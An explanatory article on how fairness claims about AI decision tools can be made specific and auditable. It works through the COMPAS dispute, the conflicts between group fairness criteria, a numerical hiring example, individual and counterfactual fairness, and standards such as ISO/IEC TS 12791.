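# Auditable fairness claims for AI systems: formal verification, statistical testing and audit

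## What does it mean to claim that an AI system is fair?

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or release from jail before trial. The people who build and run these systems often describe them as fair, unbiased or free of discrimination. Strictly speaking, a fairness claim is a statement that a particular AI system meets a particular fairness criterion, which is a stated condition on how the system's decisions treat people or groups. Advertisements and press releases mostly leave the criterion out. Their statements may still be true in some sense, but it is hard to know what evidence would count against them, so outsiders don't know how to begin checking them.

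### From a person's data to a decision

Software that screens job applications, for example, may use an applicant's form, CV and perhaps a test. It turns these into numbers, such as years of experience, a test result and whether certain skills appear. A model, a mathematical rule that a computer has fitted to past cases, combines the numbers into a single score. To fit the rule, the system's developer supplies records of earlier applicants and an outcome of interest, such as how a manager later rated each of them. The computer then adjusts the rule until its scores track that outcome reasonably well.

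To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a cut-off, say 70 out of 100, above which applicants go through to interview. In many firms a recruiter then looks over the list and can overrule it.

Unfairness can come in at any of these points. If managers used to rate women's work too harshly, a model that accurately fits their ratings will reproduce that harshness. Moving the cut-off changes the share of each group that passes, often by different amounts, even though the model stays the same. A recruiter who makes exceptions mainly for people who resemble the existing staff can undo the developer's efforts to prevent unfairness. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people, normally controls the cut-off and employs the recruiter, and the developer may see neither. An applicant therefore learns very little about how the employer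 will treat her from a developer's claim that its model is fair, even if the claim is accurate.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, for which the law or the fairness claim forbids unjustified differences between groups. US law has long recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats people differently because of the attribute, for instance by setting women a higher pass mark. Disparate impact occurs when an employer applies a rule that doesn't mention the attribute but excludes one group far more than another. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff excludes many more women than men.

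Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not guarantee that a model is fair. A model that isn't given applicants' sex can still score them lower for career breaks, which more women than men have taken. Disparate impact depends on which applicants are selected, whether or not the model uses the protected attribute.

Unequal results never automatically violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against job discrimination. Knappenberger (2026) summarises the established procedure in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. A plaintiff had to show a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that caused it. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. For example, a warehouse could keep a height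 rule if its shelves were high enough to justify it and the plaintiff could not show that an alternative, such as providing ladders, existed.

That procedure is now in dispute. Knappenberger reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called unconstitutional the Title VII guidelines issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute. The office objected that the guidelines allowed liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and pressed employers towards race-based decisions. It reads disparate-impact law as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In December the commission approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*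 (2026). Neither step amends the statute, and courts need not follow the office's opinion.

The meaning of the claim "Our tool complies with discrimination law" changed within a single year. Anyone who wants a fairness claim to mean the same thing under any administration can state a specific measure instead, such as "Our tool selects men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other."

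### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over an algorithm's fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A company then called Northpointe made the tool. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Most defendants answer a questionnaire on entering jail, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica got the scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending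 because police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. ProPublica then compared labels with outcomes for 7,214 people, grouping medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
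| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled "higher risk". Northpointe focused on how often that label was correct. It was about equally reliable for both races, correct for 63% of the black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

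ProPublica and Northpointe can both be right because they divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica sorted defendants by whether they reoffended and checked how they had been labeled, while Northpointe sorted them by label and checked how many reoffended. The totals depend on each group's base rate, meaning how common reoffending is in that group. In the Broward data the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when base rates differ, a tool whose labels are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. She first posted the paper online in October 2016, and hers was one of four groups of scholars that reached this conclusion separately that year, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable,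 Researchers Say*.

Chouldechova also reinterpreted the scores so that COMPAS was wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The labels then proved correct for 69% of the black defendants who received them, up from 63%, and still for 59% of the white ones. The change met ProPublica's standard of fairness but widened the gap under Northpointe's from four percentage points to ten. She told ProPublica that to get equal outcomes, "You would have to treat people differently". In an employment case, that would conflict with the rule against disparate treatment.

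Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores together with high ones inflated the number of false alarms. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* quotes the company's manual, according to which both medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the disparity grew, and black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk.

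Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's data that had gone unnoticed for three years. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two full years, unless they had already reoffended, so its data included 998 too many reoffenders. Without them, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffended falls from 61% to 52%. The share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk does not change, because the calculation leaves reoffenders out. ProPublica's headline comparison therefore still holds, but the labels, whose reliability was the basis of Northpointe's defence, look a good deal less reliable than either side had thought. Barenstein was able to find the error because ProPublica had put its data online.

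This arithmetic does not settle which comparison should matter when a judge decides whom to release. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors (2016) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the disagreement was fundamentally about an ethical question, what fairness means, and Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The question is still disputed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the view that both parties were right because they measured different things. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) is less even-handed, reporting that models such as COMPAS amplify a racial bias already in the data and that correcting for it does not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

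The episode does show, more narrowly, that "COMPAS is not racially biased" was too loose a claim for any figure in the table to refute, because its defenders could always point to another row. ProPublica's count would have refuted the more specific claim that Black and white defendants who do not reoffend are equally likely to get a higher-risk label.

### A hiring tool with fixed numbers

To illustrate these comparisons, suppose a hiring tool judges 1,000 applicants from two groups, A and B, and everyone knows which applicants are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. Real employers almost never know this, especially about applicants they rejected. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

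| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 120 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 96 |
| Unqualified | 300 | 280 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 56 |
| All selected | 300 | 152 |

The tool meets ProPublica's standard because its error rates are the same for groups A and B. However, it selects 50% of group A and only 38% of group B. It also fails Northpointe's standard, because 80% of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 63% of those it selects from B. COMPAS roughly met Northpointe's standard but failed ProPublica's.

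The discrepancy comes entirely from the difference in base rates, since half of group A is qualified compared with 30% of group B. The example takes these rates as given, but in practice one would want to know why they differ and whether "qualified" was a sensible measure. Even if everyone agreed on all the counts, an employer could call this tool fair and a rejected applicant from group B could call it unfair, both citing true figures.

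### Proof, statistical test and audit

Suppose the employer commits itself to something definite. What sort of evidence could back it up?

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a model meets a precisely stated condition. For the hiring tool, a proof might show that switching the applicant's group from A to B would not change the decision on any possible application form. Unlike a sample of any size, the proof covers people who have not applied yet. But it covers only the model and the stated condition, not a recruiter's decision to overrule the tool's list.

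A statistical test uses a sample of decisions to draw a conclusion about a wider population, with a stated chance of error. A tester could use the 1,000 decisions above to calculate how often a gap as wide as 50% against 38% would occur by chance if the tool selected both groups at the same rate in the long run. The tester does not need to see inside the model. The conclusion applies only to people who resemble those in the sample.

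An audit is a systematic evaluation against stated criteria. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the developer and the deployer. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find a company's internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

An audit is a procedure that may use both proofs and tests, so it is a mistake to treat the three as rivals, as people often do. An auditor of the hiring tool might check the developer's proof, confirm that the model in the proof is the one the employer runs, test a sample of last year's decisions, and read the logs and interview recruiters to learn how often they overrule the software. If the auditor does none of these things and only reads the developer's brochure, the result may still be called an audit.

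An audit's stated criteria matter as much as its investigative work. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica's work as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias in COMPAS. By their own definition, an audit typically measures a system against predefined standards, and Northpointe rejected the standard ProPublica used, which was equal error rates. The finding is sound by that standard, but a claim of bias that doesn't name the standard is open to the same complaint as Northpointe's denial.

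### When a claim is auditable

An auditable claim is a fairness claim specific enough, with evidence open enough, that an independent person could find it false.

The claim "Our hiring tool is fair" is too vague to audit. "Our hiring tool selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups" is much more specific, though a full claim would also state details such as which applicants it covers and how large a deviation it tolerates. Even the more specific claim is not auditable if the employer keeps its hiring decisions and the applicants' qualifications private, because no outsider could show that the claim is false. It becomes auditable when an outsider has access to those records.

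Under this definition, a claim is auditable if a person could find out that it was false, so both true and false claims can be auditable. The sentence about 80% is auditable and true of the invented tool. "Our hiring tool selects both groups at the same rate" is also auditable, but the figures of 300 and 152 show that it is false. A company that makes auditable claims risks being caught if they are false, and that risk is the main reason to take such claims seriously.

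Evidence about a system can be open to scrutiny even if the developer does not publish the model. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency (whether information about a system is available) and explainability (whether humans can understand how it reaches its decisions). Both help an auditor, but an outsider can sometimes test a system without either. ProPublica, for example, used scores and court records to test a specific claim about who was wrongly labelled, without having the formula behind the scores.

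## How is fairness turned into a condition that can be checked?

A fairness claim is specific enough to check when it names a quantity that an outsider could calculate from records. For the hypothetical hiring tool, the most common criteria need only three facts about each applicant: her group, whether she is qualified, and whether the tool selected her. Researchers proposed several such criteria for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that they could not all hold at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The argument over COMPAS revived the debate about these criteria.

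### Criteria that compare groups

Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups. In the formulas below, P(selected | A) is the share of group A that the tool selects, and the bar means "among".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The hiring tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, so it fails. The impact ratio, a common measure of the shortfall, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For B, it is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Selecting eight more applicants from B, 160 instead of 152, would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8.

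The four-fifths rule, which comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employee selection, is only a rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.76 between two groups' selection rates doesn't prove discrimination, and a ratio of 0.85 doesn't rule it out. The rule is also crude because it considers only that ratio. An employer that selects 90% of one group and 75% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects 10% of the first group and 25% of the second. An employer that selects 2% and 1.5% fails, even though the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

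Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match. Second, it forbids accurate decisions when base rates differ. A hiring tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of A and 30% of B. Its impact ratio would be 0.60, lower than that of the real tool, whose mistakes bring the two rates closer together.

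Their alternative is equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

The hiring tool meets this condition exactly, at 80% and 20%. A looser version, equal opportunity, keeps only the requirement about qualified people. A perfectly accurate tool always passes both. But checking either one requires a trustworthy record of who is qualified, which demographic parity does not need.

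Predictive parity reverses the question and asks how many of the selected people are qualified:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

Precision, the share of people selected by the tool who are qualified, is 80% in group A and 63% in group B, so the tool fails predictive parity. For tools that produce scores, the related requirement is calibration: among people with the same score, the same share must be qualified in each group. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the scores above the cut-off may be spread differently in each group.

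### Criteria that compare individuals

We cannot tell from any of these figures whether a particular woman from group B would have got an interview if she had belonged to group A. Criteria based on such figures are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", because they depend only on the group, the outcome and the decision. Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that people would judge very differently.

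Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how different they are with respect to the job. M(x) gives the chance of each possible decision when the tool assesses x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of selection. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of selection, the other must have between 60% and 80%.

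This condition is hard to meet with a fixed pass mark. If the pass mark is 70, the tool always rejects an applicant who scores 69 and always passes one who scores 70, which the formula allows only if the two are as different as people can be. To satisfy the condition, an employer would usually have to make decisions near the pass mark partly random. A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance, whatever their qualifications, satisfies it perfectly.

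The harder problem is choosing d, the measure of how different two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which two applicants each have a year's experience, but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. A company that has never considered the question can't say whether the first is closer to the second than to some third candidate, or by how much. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, but notes that no sample can guarantee the condition for every pair. The simplest version of the condition avoids this difficulty by treating two people as identical if they differ only in the protected attribute, so changing that attribute alone must never change the decision.

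This simple version ignores the attribute's effects on other features. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer passes the simple test because changing the race on the form doesn't change the price. It still overcharges people of that race for a preference that, in their case, is unrelated to accidents.

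Counterfactual fairness asks what would have happened if the person had belonged to the other group all along:

P(Ŷ[G←a] = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ[G←b] = y | X = x, G = a)

G is the group, X is the person's other data, and Ŷ[G←b] is the decision she would get if her group were b and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. Calculating this decision requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe what influences what. The analyst infers the person's background traits from her data, switches her group in the equations, and works out her new data and the new decision. In a simple linear version of the insurance case, an insurer that uses both race and car colour is counterfactually fair, because its model can then subtract the effect of race on car colour.

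The weak point of counterfactual fairness is the equations in its causal model. Kusner and Loftus admit in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that data alone generally cannot identify the right causal model, because many models fit the same data. Two competent analysts can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. Others can challenge a claim of counterfactual fairness only if the claimant publishes the model, and much of the challenge will then be about the model's assumptions.

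### Why the group criteria conflict

The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity follows from counting. Take a group in which a share p is qualified, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The tool rightly selects TPR × p of the group and wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p). If PPV stands for precision, the ratio of wrong to right selections is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the identity in Chouldechova's paper:

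FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B. If both groups had the same precision and true positive rate, their different values of p would make their false positive rates differ.

Suppose the developer keeps group A's selections the same, still selects 96 of the 120 qualified applicants from group B, and changes only how many unqualified applicants from B are selected.

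| Group B | Equal error rates (the original tool) | Equal precision | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified and selected | 56 of 280 (20%) | 24 of 280 (9%) | 104 of 280 (37%) |
| All selected | 152 (38%) | 120 (30%) | 200 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 63% | 80% | 48% |

Each column meets one criterion and fails the other two. Equal precision makes the impact ratio worse, and equal selection rates make precision worse.

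Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a similar reason. When the groups have equal error rates, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates), which here is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. This gap disappears only if the base rates match or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within each group, the same average score, q, for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score, u, for unqualified people in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. In the hiring example the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so 0.5q + 0.5u = 0.5 and 0.3q + 0.7u = 0.3. The only solution is q = 1 and u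 = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Equal base rates and perfect prediction are the only exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Chouldechova's identity allows a slightly broader exception for yes-or-no decisions, since a tool that never selects an unqualified person has 100% precision and no false positives in either group, even if it overlooks some qualified people. Neither result depends on how the scores or decisions are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer can't avoid the constraint by going back to recruiters.

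Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness: whenever the two groups' data differ at all, some unlisted criterion is violated, even if base rates are equal. But they count nearly any statistical difference between the groups as a violation, including differences that nobody would think unfair. Their theorem is a good reason to distrust the sentence "we tested for fairness and the tool passed", but it is not an objection to a claim that names its criteria.

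### What a tolerance changes

The discussion so far concerns exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. A claim can instead include a tolerance, which is the largest departure from equality it allows. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility often disappears with a modest tolerance. They found that, with a tolerance of five percentage points, many combinations of error rates and precision satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, provided the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

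The hiring tool, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B, is right at that limit. If group B gets the full benefit of the tolerance on both error rates, the tool selects 85% of B's qualified applicants (102) and 15% of its unqualified ones (42). Precision in B then rises to 71%, still nine points below A's 80%. A more accurate tool would bring the two groups' precision close enough. If it selected 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants from A, and 85% and 5% from B, precision would be 89% in A and 88% in B.

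Bell and colleagues also used real data for sixteen prediction tasks. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the outcome was more common among rural pupils (40%) than urban ones (28%), software found acceptable selections ranging from 5% to 90% of pupils. For the Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, it found none. Rates near 50% leave more room for acceptable selections than rates near zero, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether one exists. The software knew every pupil's true outcome when it made its selections, so the experiment shows that an acceptable selection exists but doesn't show that anyone could train a model to find it.

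Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. This is compatible with Bell's result because "approximately" can cover a wide range. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) built a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time. They report small violations of these criteria and little loss of performance.

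*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) explains why accuracy helps. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, the weighted violations of calibration and of equal average scores add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of qualified applicants and its share of unqualified ones. Group B makes up 29% of qualified applicants and 48% of unqualified ones, so the multiplier is about 0.2 in size. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one criterion to the other, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. But violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

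Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the criteria to different things. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar found conditions under which a developer can calibrate the scores and still equalize the error rates of the decisions based on them. If a group's disadvantage is one of the causes of the recorded outcome, Kusner and colleagues would instead predict a version of the outcome with that influence removed. For anyone who accepts their causal model, this removes the conflict by construction.

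### Groups, populations and outcomes

A full fairness claim must specify which groups to compare, as well as a formula and a tolerance. Suppose half of each group in the hiring example are women, and the tool selects 174 of the 300 women and 126 of the 300 men in A, and 52 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men in B. The totals for A and B are as before. Men and women overall have the same selection rate, 226 of 500, so an employer could truthfully claim equality between the sexes. Yet the tool selects 58% of the women in A and 26% of the women in B, an impact ratio of 0.45.

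Intersectional groups are defined by a combination of attributes, such as race and sex. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest base-rate gap among these groups is at least as wide as the gap between the broader groups, which makes the criteria harder to reconcile. There can also be too many groups to measure well. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 groups, more than the hiring tool has applicants, and rates for very small groups are unreliable.

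The choice of population matters just as much. With its error rates fixed, the tool's selection rate for any group is 20% plus 0.6 times the share of the group that is qualified. If a recruitment drive raised that share in group B from 30% to 40%, the tool would select 44% of B, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.88. The same software would then pass the four-fifths rule, because selection rates depend partly on who applies.

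The outcome used to check fairness may be the wrong one. Evidence of this comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied software that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care programmes. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The study used the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

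The software predicted the cost of care, which its developers used as a stand-in for the need for care. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. But the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to treatment. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

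A claim that the score was calibrated across races would therefore have been true for cost and false for health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed the usual validity checks, because it is well measured and predicts the use of services. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because they had data on diagnoses as well as costs. The hiring tool has the same problem if "qualified" means "rated highly by a manager". Equalized odds would then hold for the ratings, and an auditor who had only the ratings could not tell whether they were fair.

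### Who should choose, and whether the law accepts a formula

Developers usually make these choices, and they have an interest in the result. The hiring tool's developer would naturally report equalized odds, the one group criterion the tool meets. To avoid relying on the company's good faith, Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator impose the measure of similarity or a civil rights organisation propose one, and that the measure be public and open to revision. Kusner and Loftus propose a rotating panel of specialists and affected people.

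Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want affected communities to influence a system's objective before anyone deploys it. They anticipate and accept the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. But they argue that whoever chose to predict cost had already made policy, and that an audit that starts from that choice can certify it. This seems right, though it doesn't settle whose view should prevail when affected groups disagree, as qualified and unqualified applicants may well do.

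Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that no metric reliably captures discrimination as European Union law understands it. Judges decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and which statistics are relevant. The law deliberately avoids fixed thresholds. A developer who builds one metric into software makes a decision that belongs to the court, and can pick whichever metric makes the product look fairest.

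They partly answer this objection themselves by recommending a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for a judge to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the people rejected, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. In the hiring example, group B makes up 34% of those selected and 45% of those rejected, which looks like a disadvantage. But B makes up 29% of both the selected and the rejected among qualified applicants, and 48% of both among unqualified applicants, so the disparity disappears. The judge must still decide whether "qualified" is a legitimate basis for the comparison.

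*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that courts, as well as computer scientists, often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A formula makes some of these assumptions visible. A claim can also be useful without being a legal verdict. If an employer states that its tool's true positive rates for two named groups differed by no more than two percentage points among last year's applicants, a court may find the statement irrelevant, but anyone with the records can check whether it is true.

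## What must a fairness claim state before anyone can audit it?

An employer that has chosen a fairness criterion can still dispute almost any finding against it by objecting that the auditor tested last year's software, counted the wrong applicants or read too much into a small sample. The employer's claim is auditable only if its wording rules out these objections in advance. This section starts with the claim "Our hiring tool is unbiased" and closes its gaps one at a time.

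### From slogan to claim

A fairness claim must replace "unbiased" with a specific criterion. Suppose the employer chooses equal true positive rates and claims, "Our hiring tool selects qualified applicants from groups A and B at the same rate." The employer must name the groups, or it could later switch to whichever comparison looks best. It must also define "qualified." A manager's later rating won't work because rejected applicants never receive one. The employer could instead base the definition on a work-sample test that every applicant takes, graded by markers who know neither the applicant's group nor the tool's decision.

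"Our hiring tool" is also vague, because developers keep updating their software. If an auditor finds a gap in version 3.1, the employer can answer that it now uses version 3.2, and can do the same after every audit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, therefore calls for claims to identify the versions of both the model and the system around it. A hiring claim must also state the pass mark and the stage at which the auditor should count. If recruiters struck 24 of the 96 qualified group B applicants off the tool's list, B's rate would be 80% after the software's screening but 60% after the recruiters' review.

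A fairness claim must also state the population and period it covers, and the employer must count every applicant who falls within them. Otherwise, an employer with two years of results for several kinds of job can quote whichever quarter and job look best.

The employer also needs to set its tolerance before anyone sees the results. The tool selected 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, so the observed gap is zero. But B had only 120 qualified applicants, so this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 out of 100 samples, runs from 8.5 percentage points in A's favour to 8.5 in B's. An employer that had promised a gap of at most five points cannot tell from these data whether it kept its promise. If it could set the tolerance afterwards, it could choose ten points and claim to have met it.

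With a tolerance of five points, the evidence is inconclusive, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The claim passes if critics must show that the gap exceeds five points, but it fails on the same data if the employer must show that the gap does not. Unless the employer states its method, the error rate and the burden of proof, each side can claim that the result supports its position.

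Missing data can hide a gap altogether. Suppose 30 more qualified applicants left the question about their group blank, and the tool selected 12 of them. If the employer leaves them out, the measured gap is still zero. But if all 30 belonged to B, the tool selected 108 of B's 150 qualified applicants, or 72%, which is eight points below A.

The claim also needs an expiry date, because the software and the applicants will change, and it needs to say who may see the records. With those additions, the slogan becomes something like this:

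> With a pass mark of 70, version 3.2 of our screening tool selects qualified applicants from groups A and B at rates that differ by no more than ten percentage points, before recruiters change the list. "Qualified" means scoring at least 60 on a work-sample test that every applicant sits and that markers grade without knowing the applicant's group or the tool's decision. The claim covers applicants for our call-centre jobs in 2026 and 2027, and lapses early if we change the model, the pass mark or the application form. Our evidence is the records of all 1,000 people who applied in the first half of 2026. We will withdraw the claim unless the 95% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between -10 and +10 percentage points. If an applicant's group or test result is missing, we assume whichever value widens the gap most. We published these terms in December 2025, before we collected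 the data. Regulators, unions and researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement may have the anonymised records.

### What would refute it

Suppose an auditor recounts the records and confirms the figures for group A. If the tool selected 72 or fewer of B's 120 qualified applicants, the whole interval lies beyond the ten-point limit, and the auditor can call the claim false, with the stated chance of error. If it selected between 73 and 94, the interval straddles the limit, and the employer must withdraw the claim because it accepted the burden of proof. If the employer had put that burden on its critics, it could keep making the claim even at 73, where the tool would have selected 61% of B's qualified applicants and 80% of A's. The true figure of 96 supports the claim, but at 94 the employer would have had to withdraw it.

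An auditor could also challenge the claim without redoing the count, for instance by finding that the employer switched to version 3.3 in March or that the markers could see the tool's decisions.

The claim does not cover selection rates, and B's impact ratio is still 0.76. A rejected applicant from B may well think that the employer chose the wrong criterion or that ten points is far too lax, but she can see what she disagrees with because the claim states both the criterion and the tolerance.

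### Model cards, technical files and ISO/IEC TS 12791

Few companies put all of this in one paragraph. More often they scatter it across several documents. The best known are model cards and datasheets, which date from the late 2010s. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) describes a model card as a record of a model's intended use, limitations and performance. A datasheet, or data card, does the same for a dataset. Google's version covers the funders, the balance of sensitive groups, and where people collected and labelled the data. This information is useful, but a developer could fill in every field without committing to a tolerance or to any result that would count as failure.

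Developers often don't fill in the fields. Verma and colleagues report that many regard documentation as slow, optional and unnecessary in a fast-moving industry, and that the requirements for AI are unclear and not rigorously enforced.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation, keep logs and inform the organisations that use their systems. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, explain that Article 10 also requires developers to look for possible biases in their data and take appropriate steps against them, but largely leaves standards bodies to work out what "appropriate" means.

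One document of this kind already exists. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, produced the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have adopted it. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers a good many of the parts in the rewritten claim:

- An organisation must document the conditions under which it will evaluate the system, which can include the relevant groups and the place of use.
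- It must set tolerances before the evaluation, justify them and make them testable. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical.
- It must explain its choice of metrics. For the options, the draft points to an earlier catalogue, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), which includes equalized odds and demographic parity.
- It must check whether missing or corrupted data are spread evenly across the groups at risk.
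- Its test report must state when to repeat the tests. A new user population, a new use or a drift in the data can all call for reassessment.
- A supplier that withholds information must disclose how much it is withholding and justify doing so.

The draft also explains how a company that deliberately leaves sex out of its model's training data can still test for sex bias, although the omission is a common excuse for not testing. In its example, a credit-scoring firm trains its model without that variable but records it separately for testing.

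However, the draft sets no maximum difference between groups and no error rate for the tests. The tolerances it requires are for "functional correctness", meaning how accurately the system does its job, so an employer could apparently comply without limiting the difference in selection rates. The draft lists independent audits as a possible testing method but doesn't require them.

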